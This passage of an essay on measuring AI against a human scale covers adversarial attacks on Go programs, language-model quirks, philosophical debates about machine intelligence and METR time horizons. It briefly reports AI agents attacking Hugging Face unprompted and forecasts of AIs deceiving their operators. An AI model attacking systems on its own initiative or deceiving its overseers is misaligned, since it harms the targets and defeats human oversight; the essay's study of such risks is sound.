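People can use the attacker's strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his own against a top-ranked KataGo bot, without help from a computer. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. TechSpot's *Human Go player thoroughly beats AI* reports that he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at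 Go with help from a bot*, he called the method "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. Other players have since used it against several more strong programs.

### Attempts to fix the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences and trained new attackers against each:

| Defence | What changed | Attacker's wins when the defender ran 65,536 simulations per move |
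|---|---|---|
| Practice positions | KataGo's developer added positions containing loops to its training | 56% |
| Repeated rounds | An attacker and a defender took turns improving against each other nine times | 42% |
| A new network | The researchers replaced KataGo's usual type of neural network with a transformer, the type used in language models | 78% |

The first two defences worked well against attacks the defender had met in training, but attacks that used slightly different loops, or different stones inside them, could still beat it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against. The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the defender trained over repeated rounds when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4 per cent when the defender ran 4,096.

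Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness unrelated to loops. One attacker got KataGo to give away two stones when a rule against repeating positions would stop it from recapturing. KataGo's network receives the moves that rule forbids as part of its input, yet the attacker won 91 per cent of games at 512 simulations. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) reports that ELF OpenGo, an older superhuman program, often mishandled ladders, a pattern that beginners learn. KataGo's developer dealt with ladders partly by marking them in the network's input.

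This defeat is the best evidence for a difference in kind. KataGo had played far more games and searched far more positions than any person could, and it had trained on the pattern that beat it. It still hadn't learned that a group is safe only if it can't be surrounded, a simple idea that applies to every loop.

But nobody has tested people in the same way. A researcher can't play a million games against an unchanging copy of a grandmaster, so we don't know what weaknesses a trained attacker would find. Optical illusions suggest that human vision, at least, has some. People also learn between games, so a professional who lost to the trick once would watch for it next time. KataGo could not learn during these matches, though Tseng and colleagues suggest that future defenders might.

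The cause may also be specific to how these programs learn. Since changing the network didn't help, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. They propose training with a wider range of strategies. If that worked, the weakness would be a fault of one training method, and machines trained differently might not have it.

### Winning with different skills

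Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in 1997 shows that similar results can come from different skills. The machine searched millions of times more positions than he could, yet it won the six-game match by only one point. Kasparov must have had some large advantage that nearly made up for its speed, probably better judgement about which moves deserved attention. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from the result that Deep Blue judged positions like a world champion.

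That difference did not last. DeepMind's later chess network used almost no search and still played at grandmaster level against people. Machines had learned a skill they once did without, so today's differences in method between machines and people may also disappear.

### Language models and improbable answers

Researchers can also look for unusual weaknesses in language models by considering what the models were trained to do. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Embers of Autoregression*, much as biologists relate an animal's abilities to the problems it faces. Clark's nutcracker, a bird that stores thousands of seeds each year, has better spatial memory than a related jay that depends less on stored food. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next word of internet text, so McCoy and colleagues predicted that the models would do better when the right answer was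 a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter.

McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. It correctly decoded a sentence shifted by 13 places, which is over 100 times more common online than a shift of 12. When they shifted the same sentence by 12, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply the same number by 7/5 and add 31.

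In 2024, McCoy and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1, an early reasoning model, in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*:

| Model and task | Correct when the answer was likely text | Correct when it was unlikely text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| GPT-4, decoding a message | 51% | 13% |
| o1, decoding a message | 92% | 47% |

Even on the messages it did worst on, o1 did almost as well as GPT-4 had done on easy ones. It also did almost as well on rare tasks as on common ones, scoring 100 per cent when it made acronyms from the first letter of each word and 99.9 per cent when it used the second. But when the tasks were harder, it again did better on the common ones. If all the words began with the same letter, for example, o1 was better at putting them in alphabetical order than in reverse.

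McCoy and colleagues concluded from the original study that we should treat language models as "a distinct type of system" rather than evaluate them as if they were people. That is good advice for choosing tests, but it does not show that machine and human cognition differ in kind. People also find it harder to copy nonsense than an ordinary sentence, and we often read a misspelt word as the word we expected. The errors themselves look less alike, since a person who lost her place while decoding would probably write gibberish or give up, while GPT-4 produced a fluent sentence about the apocalypse.

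Newer models still depend on familiar material, at least without help. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) tested five leading models on 80 programming problems in different languages. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in an obscure language was 11.2 per cent, in Befunge-98, where instructions run in several directions across a grid. The problems were the same, so the drop came from the language. But an experienced Python programmer would also struggle with Befunge at first, so we would learn more from the result if people had tried the same problems with the same instructions.

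Machines may be able to work around this weakness. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) uses the same languages and describes agents adapting through metaprogramming, or writing programs that write other programs. For instance, an agent could write a Python program that produces the Befunge code. Similarly, a model that can run code can decode any shifted message, however unlikely the answer, with a few lines of Python, as a careful person might.

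### Can people learn what machines know?

If machines and people thought in entirely different ways, people would struggle to learn more from a machine than its answers. Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could learn more than that from AlphaZero. They searched its network for patterns of activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from worse ones it had considered, and treated each pattern as a concept. They kept the concepts that were uncommon in human games and that another network could learn from examples.

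Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on these concepts, saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles, some by much more than others. But there were only four players and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves, so we can't be sure how much of the improvement came from the concepts. Schut and colleagues had also discarded the concepts that a second network couldn't learn, and those may be the least like human concepts. The study therefore suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unusual knowledge, but it doesn't show how much.

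Professional Go players have had much longer to learn from machines. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) measured what they call tension in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when settling one area of the board would affect many others. The researchers had KataGo estimate who would end up owning each point, added a stone at random, and checked which areas changed together.

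Tension in professional Go games was fairly steady until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked in the years after AlphaGo's victory, and then settled above its old level. In the middle of a game, professionals now play with almost as much tension as Leela Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. AlphaGo can't have started the rise, which began eight years before its victory, though weaker programs that searched by simulating games already existed. High tension isn't a skill in itself, because random moves produce more of it than professionals do. Modern professionals seem to have learned to play more complicated positions, but they make more mistakes as the fights accumulate.

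### Do separately trained networks become alike?

Machines and people might also become more alike because both have to understand the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks trained on different data represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, an idea they named the Platonic representation hypothesis.

To test it, Huh and colleagues gave photographs to one network and their captions to another. For each photograph, they listed the others that the first network represented most similarly, then checked how many of their captions were also among the closest to its caption in the second network. A photograph of a beagle, for example, should be close to other photographs of dogs, and its caption close to other captions about dogs. Better language models matched networks trained on images more closely, but the highest score was only about 0.16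 out of 1. The researchers did not know whether this score reflected weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

Later tests have given mixed support for the hypothesis. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of different text models without any examples of matching pairs, which would be very difficult if the models organised language in unrelated ways. But in 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that larger networks can score higher on similarity measures by chance. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Different networks still placed the same items close together, which supports a narrower version of the hypothesis.

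Agreement between networks doesn't show that they are becoming like people. Photographs and captions reflect what people notice and how they describe it, so networks trained on them share a human source. Networks can also make the same mistake. The looping attack worked against many of the superhuman Go programs that several teams had built separately. An attacker trained only against KataGo won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero, which almost no professional could hope to beat.

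### Models that behave like people

A network can also learn to predict people's behaviour directly. Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) trained an existing language model on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, usually predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. It also predicted choices well in some modified experiments, such as ones that put a new story around the same problem.

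Critics replied that a model can predict people's choices without thinking as people do. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall 256 digits in a memory test, while people usually recall about seven. Other researchers removed or changed the instructions for an experiment and found that, in some tasks, Centaur could still predict fairly well what people had chosen with the original instructions. It may have relied partly on patterns in earlier choices, such as a tendency to repeat whatever worked last time.

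In Marr's terms, Centaur often gives the same answers as people, but the critics doubt that it uses the same method. A tide table, for example, predicts the height of the sea without working like the sea. Centaur could still help a company predict how customers will respond to a price, as long as the situation isn't very different from the experiments.

Studying what happens inside a model gives more direct evidence of how it reaches its answers. According to global workspace theory, the brain runs many specialised processes at once and makes a small amount of information at a time available to all of them. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues reported signs of a similar workspace in a language model. If other researchers confirm the finding in more models, language models and brains would share part of their organisation as well as many of their answers. They could still differ in what enters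 the workspace and in what the specialised processes do with it.

### The brain as a general learner

How different we should expect machines to be from us also depends on how much of the human mind is built in. Some evolutionary psychologists see the mind as a collection of separate programs, each evolved for a task such as recognising faces or choosing a mate. If they are right, a machine without that evolutionary history would lack much of what is distinctive about human thinking. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, an online essay, defends nearly the opposite view, that the brain starts with a general way of learning, a rough layout and a few simple circuits, and learns almost everything else.

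The essay cites as evidence an experiment in which researchers rewired newborn ferrets so that signals from the eyes went to the part of the brain that normally handles sound. That part developed features typical of the visual brain, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people also learn to navigate by listening to echoes, using brain areas that normally process vision.

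These cases show that brain tissue is flexible, but not that it starts out blank. The essay accepts that the same regions do the same jobs in nearly everyone, which seems to be evidence for built-in programs. The human knack for finding short routes but not long ones also suggests that some abilities are built in.

Even if the essay is right, brains and artificial networks could learn in different ways. Neuroscientists don't agree on how the brain does anything equivalent to the procedure that trains networks, and people learn from far fewer examples. But if the essay is right, the difference between a person and KataGo comes more from KataGo's being trained only on Go than from an unbridgeable gap between two kinds of mind.

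### Are machines optimised for search and simulation?

People who expect machines to think differently in kind sometimes say that evolution shaped human minds for survival, while developers optimise machine minds for search and simulation. This description fits AlphaZero and AlphaProof well, because both depend heavily on search.

It fits language models less well, because they begin by learning to predict text that people wrote. They pick up human facts, arguments and habits from that text before developers train them to work through problems at length. GPT-4 made mistakes with coded messages because this first stage of training made it tend to produce the kind of sentence people write. O1 had extra training in reasoning but still showed a weaker form of the same tendency. McCoy and colleagues therefore think we have to consider every kind of training a system has received, which in a reasoning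 model includes both imitation and something closer to search.

People search and simulate too, so search and simulation are a poor way to separate human minds from machine minds. But people do much less of both than AlphaZero, which helps explain why it plays differently from a grandmaster.

### What follows for the human scale

If the remaining differences are only of degree, the human scale should become more reliable for judging machines as they improve. Odd failures would become rarer with better training, and a machine that performed like an experienced lawyer on many tasks would probably perform like one on the next. The progress from GPT-4 to o1 and the grandmasters' ability to learn from AlphaZero are some evidence for this view.

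If machine cognition differs in kind from human cognition, a human scale will mislead us in both directions. We will overestimate machines because we assume that a high score brings the other abilities a person with that score would have. A person who could beat every professional at Go would notice an opponent surrounding her largest group, but KataGo often fails to detect this. We will also underestimate machines because we assume that they need the skills we need. Before 2022, a Go teacher might reasonably have said that a program would have to understand loops of stones to become superhuman.

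*Beyond the Imitation Game* argues that the human scale will become less useful over time, because machines that explore and adapt for themselves will develop goals and ways of thinking increasingly unlike ours. This is speculative, and the essay says that current models cannot yet adapt in this way. Machines trained on human text could also remain fairly similar to us, while those trained mainly through their own experience become less so.

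The evidence so far shows clear differences in method but does not show that any of them is permanent. KataGo's weakness persisted through two years of attempts to fix it, while the gap in performance between common and rare tasks shrank greatly within about a year. Until researchers can predict which weaknesses will last, an employer shouldn't treat a machine's exam results as she would a job applicant's. She should test the machine on the work she wants done and pay someone to try to make it fail.

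## Does reaching human level settle any philosophical question?

An employer who has thoroughly tested a machine on the work she needs done may not care how it thinks. But people also expect human-level AI to settle whether machines are really intelligent, whether they understand or feel anything, and whether we could wrong them. Performance on tasks can settle these questions only if intelligence, understanding, feeling or moral standing depends on how well a machine performs.

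### Turing's game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too meaningless to discuss, and that it was absurd to settle it by polling people on how they use the words. He replaced it with a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight and type answers to an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

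In Turing's test, typed answers hide voice and appearance, and the questions can cover anything from chess to sonnets. Turing accepted that a machine might think very differently from a person and fail for that reason, so he treated passing as sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

Turing's best argument was about consistency. The surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that if we demand direct proof of feelings, nobody can be sure that anyone else thinks. In practice we adopt the "polite convention that everyone thinks". An examiner questions a student about a poem to find out whether she understands it or has only memorised it, and Turing thought we should judge a machine's answers in the same way.

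Turing predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool an average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time after five minutes of questioning. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California San Diego, judges who conversed with both a person and the language model GPT-4.5 took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time. The judges must therefore have been looking for signs of being human that many people don't show.

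People can also be easy to fool. The philosopher Ned Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and asking about them. Its inventor's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately.

### A machine with every answer stored

Block therefore considered a definition that doesn't need a judge: intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to any series of remarks. By intelligence he meant the ability to think at all, as opposed to being cleverer than somebody else. He then described a machine that would satisfy the definition without being able to think:

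1. Nobody can type more than a certain amount in an hour, so there is a finite number of possible hour-long conversations.
2. A huge team of programmers lists every conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They might use the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and types the next line.
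4. After each new remark, the machine finds a conversation that matches everything so far and again types the next line.

Block says this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and who looks like a genius only to people who don't know his method.

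Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it, but he doesn't require a machine to think as we do. He would call Martians intelligent if they talked, traded and wrote scientific papers as well as people, even if their minds worked very differently from ours. A machine built by engineers might also have intelligence of its own if it could learn and solve problems.

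Nobody could build Block's machine, because its table would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms, which is about 10^80. Block supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations. Storing only one reply to each remark would still leave 10^750 conversations, because the other person's 50 remarks could vary. Even then, the table would need more entries than there are atoms by the other person's sixth remark.

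Block rightly replies that he only needs the machine to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition. But most people who judge a machine by its conversation are using behaviour as evidence, and the strength of that evidence depends on what could have produced the behaviour. No physical machine can store a reply to everything. One that answers well for an hour, whatever anyone asks, must compress what it has learned into a much smaller store and work out most of its replies from that, generalising to remarks nobody anticipated. DeepMind's chess network did something similar when it solved thousands of puzzles that were not in its training data.

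Defenders of the behavioural definition could require the machine to give sensible replies without a search that grows explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that this concedes his point, because the definition now refers to what happens inside the machine. He also thinks the requirement is hard to state. Human brains might not meet it if it rules out explosive growth altogether. If the machine only has to postpone that growth for long enough, a smaller table combined with some conversational tricks might pass a short test.

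*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that his machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If so, his example doesn't show that inner processes matter. But even if Block is right, his argument gives human level no special importance, because a machine could think, in his sense, while being worse than people at nearly everything, or match people for an hour without thinking.

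### Has AI already reached human-level intelligence?

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in the journal *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, they divide the evidence into three tiers:

| Tier | What a machine has to do |
|---|---|
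| Turing-test level | Show basic literacy and hold an adequate conversation |
| Expert | Win olympiad gold medals, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, and reason competently about creative and practical matters |
| Superhuman | Make revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They thought the best models had reached the first two tiers, and that demanding the third would be unfair because few people reach it.

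Chen and colleagues don't claim that machines crossed a definite line. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary". They think we can recognise that people have general intelligence and that pocket calculators don't without knowing exactly where the boundary is. They also answer several common objections:

| Objection | Answer |
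|---|---|
| Models invent facts | People have false memories and are still intelligent |
| Models have no bodies | We would call an alien intelligent if we knew it only by radio |
| Models don't form their own goals | An oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked |
| Models don't represent the physical world | They only need to predict what would happen if circumstances were different |
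| Models need far more examples than children do | A chess master who took ten years to learn plays as well as one who took a year |

Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by comparison with what people can do, but dismiss the objection about bodies as biased towards humans. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent, since people can control their bodies and the alien might not be able to. Chen and colleagues could reply that moving a limb is not a cognitive task, but they would then have to explain which tasks count as cognitive.

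The chess example shows only that the slow learner plays as well as the fast one. We might still think the fast learner is more intelligent, and on Chollet's definition she is. As Will Conner points out in another comment, the oracle won't persuade anyone who believes that general intelligence includes forming goals in new situations. They would say the oracle is knowledgeable but not generally intelligent.

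Chen and colleagues also argue that we judge other people's intelligence by their behaviour, without looking inside their heads, so we should judge machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin disagrees. A shopper can usually recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely if she learns that many people have been making convincing fakes. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours, while developers train language models on human writing, so the same answer is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a model.

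Maudlin is right to ask for more evidence, but he goes too far in saying that language models prove an unintelligent system can give good answers without being larger than the universe. That claim assumes the models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. Language models are not lookup tables, and Block admits that he can't say how "rich" a machine's processing must be for it to count as intelligent.

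Philosophers and researchers also disagree about how well the models generalise. One commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) thought the models can only interpolate, or fill the gaps between examples they have seen, but added that most human work is interpolation too. Another replied that text varies in so many ways that almost any new input lies outside the earlier examples, which makes it hard to tell interpolation from extrapolation.

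*Turing cycles* (2026) objects to the question more than to the answer, and criticises Chen and colleagues for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence".

### Feser's reply

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues never properly define intelligence. He argues that their reference to "cognitive" tasks is circular if it means tasks that require intelligence. He also argues that their definition would count a good imitation as intelligent, just as defining gold as a yellow metal would count pyrite as gold. Feser thinks abilities such as mathematics and language result from intelligence but are not intelligence itself. He defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason logically from one proposition to another.

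The charge of circularity is fair, but Feser's definition doesn't settle the dispute either. A model that writes a new proof seems to reason from one proposition to another. To call this an imitation, Feser needs his further argument that computers respond only to the physical form of symbols, never to their meaning. He compares AI to stage magic. However impressive a magician's tricks become, sleight of hand is the wrong kind of method to produce real magic. Likewise, he thinks more data and better programs can only make the simulation of intelligence more convincing.

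The comparison assumes we know which methods could produce intelligence, as we know what sleight of hand can do. But nerve cells respond to chemicals and voltages, not to meanings, so Feser's argument seems to show that brains can't think either. Feser can avoid this conclusion because he believes the human intellect is not wholly physical. Readers who don't share that belief have much less reason to accept his claims about machines.

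A commenter on Feser's blog asked whether there is any task that computers will never be able to do because they lack intelligence. Feser's essay doesn't name one. If no such task exists, no test result could resolve the dispute over whether computers are intelligent, and employers and most forecasters can ignore it.

### The Chinese room

Feser borrows the distinction between the form of symbols and their meaning from the philosopher John Searle. In *The Chinese Room* (1980), Searle imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so he sees only "meaningless squiggles", but he has rules in English for matching some squiggles with others. By following the rules, he produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. A computer also just follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough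 for understanding.

Searle argues against what he calls strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program would literally have a mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* contrasts this with weak AI, the claim that computers only simulate thinking, though such simulations can still help us study the mind.

The best-known reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the whole system, including the rules and the paper, does. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics can respond that the man's head might contain a second mind whose thoughts he can't access. This sounds strange, but so does a man memorising enough rules to discuss anything in Chinese, so our intuitions about the case may be unreliable.

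Others suggest putting the computer in a robot, so that cameras and limbs connect its symbol for a hamburger to actual hamburgers. Searle replies that the cameras would only send the man more squiggles. Another suggestion is to have the program copy the activity of every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle says a man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a large network of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

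The dispute over whether a machine understands does not depend on how well it performs. The man in Searle's Chinese room already answers as well as a native speaker, so better answers would not change Searle's mind. His opponents think understanding depends on how a system is organised or how it is connected to the world, and a system could meet either condition while talking only as well as a four-year-old.

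Some critics do rely on behaviour, because it is how we know that other people understand anything. But we credit a four-year-old with understanding from a simple conversation, years before she can do most of the cognitive tasks an adult can. Even by their standard, a machine could show understanding long before it reached human level.

### Consciousness

Understanding language is different from being conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a robot might have "dog level consciousness" without understanding language. Turing accepted that consciousness was a mystery, but he did not think anyone had to solve it before answering his question about machines.

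Greater ability can make behaviour worse evidence of feeling. A dog that yelps when someone treads on its paw hasn't read about pain, whereas a language model has learned from so many descriptions of pain that it could describe it convincingly whether or not it felt any. A commenter on Leiter Reports points out that a model's denials are weak evidence too, because developers train models to say that they are not conscious. Signs of a global workspace inside a model are more relevant than its test scores, but only if the global workspace theory of consciousness is roughly right.

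### Could we wrong a machine?

A being has moral standing if how we treat it matters for its own sake. Many philosophers follow Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that moral standing depends on whether a being can suffer, not on whether it can reason or talk. On this view, torturing a mouse is wrong because the mouse suffers. A machine far less capable than a person could likewise have moral standing if it could suffer.

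Human-level ability may not be sufficient for moral status either. If a machine could do every job but felt nothing, then on Bentham's view we could not wrong it by switching it off.

Other philosophers connect moral standing with rational agency, which takes more than the ability to suffer. A pig can suffer, for example, without being able to make a promise or accept blame for breaking one. Immanuel Kant thought that people matter in themselves because they can choose their own ends and ask whether they have good reasons for acting. He held that cruelty to animals is wrong mainly because it makes us more likely to mistreat people. In 1973 Mary Anne Warren proposed that the central features of a person with full moral rights are consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, the ability to communicate about many subjects, and a concept of oneself.

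This is the best argument for an important moral change near human level, and Deutsch's account of universal explainers would make that change sharp. But tests of human level don't measure the abilities that matter on this view. A woman with severe amnesia is still a person, although a machine with the same gap in its memory would fail a strict definition of AGI. Chen and colleagues accept that current models don't form their own goals. If a machine can have human-level intelligence without forming its own goals, it can also lack the agency that Kant thought gives people their moral importance.

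Babies are a problem for this view, because they can't reflect on their reasons either. Some of its defenders say babies matter because they will develop the ability. But the same argument might give moral standing to an unfinished machine whose developers were about to make it rational, which few people would accept. Other defenders give some standing to anything that can suffer and reserve full rights for persons. Christine Korsgaard, a leading follower of Kant, argues that we have duties to animals themselves.

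One commenter on Leiter Reports thinks people ask about human-level intelligence partly because they need to decide whether machines have moral standing. The commenter expects society to decide that they don't, because treating them as if they did would be inconvenient. That may be a good prediction, but inconvenience doesn't show that the decision would be right. The commenter also asks whether language models should have the vote, but voting requires much more than moral standing, which even babies have.

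If a model did have feelings, we would also need to know how many beings had them. Another commenter notes that we have obvious physical reasons to count Kant and Karl Marx as two people, but no such reasons to think two conversations with a model involve two beings. Suppose a company runs a million copies of a model and shuts down all but one. It may have ended 999,999 lives or none, and the model's test scores would be the same either way.

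## What could be measured instead of a single threshold?

Forecasters, employers and governments need something to track, even if no test score can show whether a machine feels anything. Researchers have proposed several alternatives to a single human-level threshold. Some divide it into grades, and others measure abilities or effects that have little to do with matching people.

### Levels of AGI

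Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, replaced the line with a grid. Most of the group worked at Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg was a member. The rows grade performance and the columns separate narrow systems from general ones:

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or slightly better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
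| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system is at a given level if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks. It is compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is judged only against that of fluent English speakers. In 2023 the leading chatbots wrote short essays at level 2 but reached only level 1 on most tasks, so they were level 1 overall.

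The grid can settle some arguments by placing each side's position at a different level. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI had already arrived fits level 1, Legg's definition fits level 2, and the OpenAI charter's fits level 4. People who use these definitions could then agree on a machine's level even if they disagree about whether to call it AGI.

Morris and colleagues did not propose a benchmark, and they left open which tasks to include and how many count as "most". A machine that reached level 3 on 80 per cent of tasks and level 1 on the rest would be at level 3 if "most" meant 75 per cent, but at level 1 if it meant 90. Aguilera Briones adds that there is no procedure for revising the levels, and that the choice of tests remains tied to the company that wrote the levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, give generality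 five levels of its own. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected that Morris and colleagues' grid allows a system to be only narrow or general.

Morris and colleagues also meant the levels to predict risks. They expected mass job losses at level 3 and machines that deceive their operators mainly at level 4 and above. They thought most of the danger below level 3 would come from what people do with AI. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 counts against this. Hundreds of agents attacked the company though nobody had told them to, when experts did not agree that any system had reached even level 2.

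### Grading machines by time

In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Ngo (2023) proposed a scale based on time. A machine is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t for each task. The machine has no time limit.

| Time the experts have | Typical tasks |
|---|---|
| 1 second | Recognise an object; judge whether a sentence is grammatical |
| 1 minute | Answer questions about a short passage |
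| 1 hour | Sit an exam; diagnose a patient |
| 1 day | Negotiate a business deal; review a scientific paper |
| 1 month | Found a startup; become proficient in a new field |
| 1 year | Almost everything |

Ngo expected machines to handle long tasks last, because even people struggle to stay coherent over months and because longer tasks give developers fewer examples. In 2023 he thought machines could already handle one-second tasks and were close to handling one-minute tasks. He guessed that t would grow tenfold every year and a half, which would bring tasks of several days around 2029 or 2030. Ngo also extends the scale to groups, and usually thinks of superintelligence as a machine that could beat all eight billion people working together for a year.

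Tasks that take a person the same amount of time can differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. Summarising a 10,000-page book and designing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month. A commenter who had worked on such a sensor thought the summary would be far easier for a language model, because the designer has to develop concepts that nobody has written down. Ngo accepted that machines would not master all month-long tasks at once, but expected them to master these tasks closer together in time than we would otherwise think.

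### METR's time horizon

METR measures something narrower. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the length of task that it completes half the time, where length means how long the task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks, runs each model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results:

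chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

- t is the time a person needs for the task.
- h is the model's 50 per cent horizon.
- b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

METR's horizon for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 25 minutes at 80 per cent (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Those two figures make b about 0.8. If the same curve held at higher success rates, GPT-5 would have a 90 per cent horizon of about 9 minutes and a 99 per cent horizon of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

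The success rate a model needs depends on how much harm a failure would do. A programmer who can test the code immediately may accept a model that works half the time, but a hospital could not accept one failure in five. Trying again does not always help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

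Measuring the newest models is difficult because METR has too few long tasks. After correcting a calculation error in March 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, but in May it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published in November, uses longer tasks. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

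That figure is much less certain than the earlier ones, because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. Timing people would be very expensive. To time three experts on each of 20 month-long tasks, METR would have to pay for five years of work.

The horizon is attractive mainly because it gives forecasters a trend to extend. A working year is about 50 times as long as a working week, so at 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach year-long software tasks in about 20 months, or around the middle of 2028.

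The trend depends on human time being a good guide to difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this with 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early growth in horizons therefore partly exaggerates how much the models improved. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises more steadily, so this flaw matters less for recent models.

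### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, and software can score most of them. METR compares the people it times to new employees who don't yet know the project. Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR looked at driving, general computer use and other tasks in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), and concluded that horizons were growing exponentially in other fields too, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

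OpenAI's records of its own research show how large the difference can be. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives the company's figures:

| Length of task for a person | Completed by agents in March 2026 | Completed in the latest figures |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

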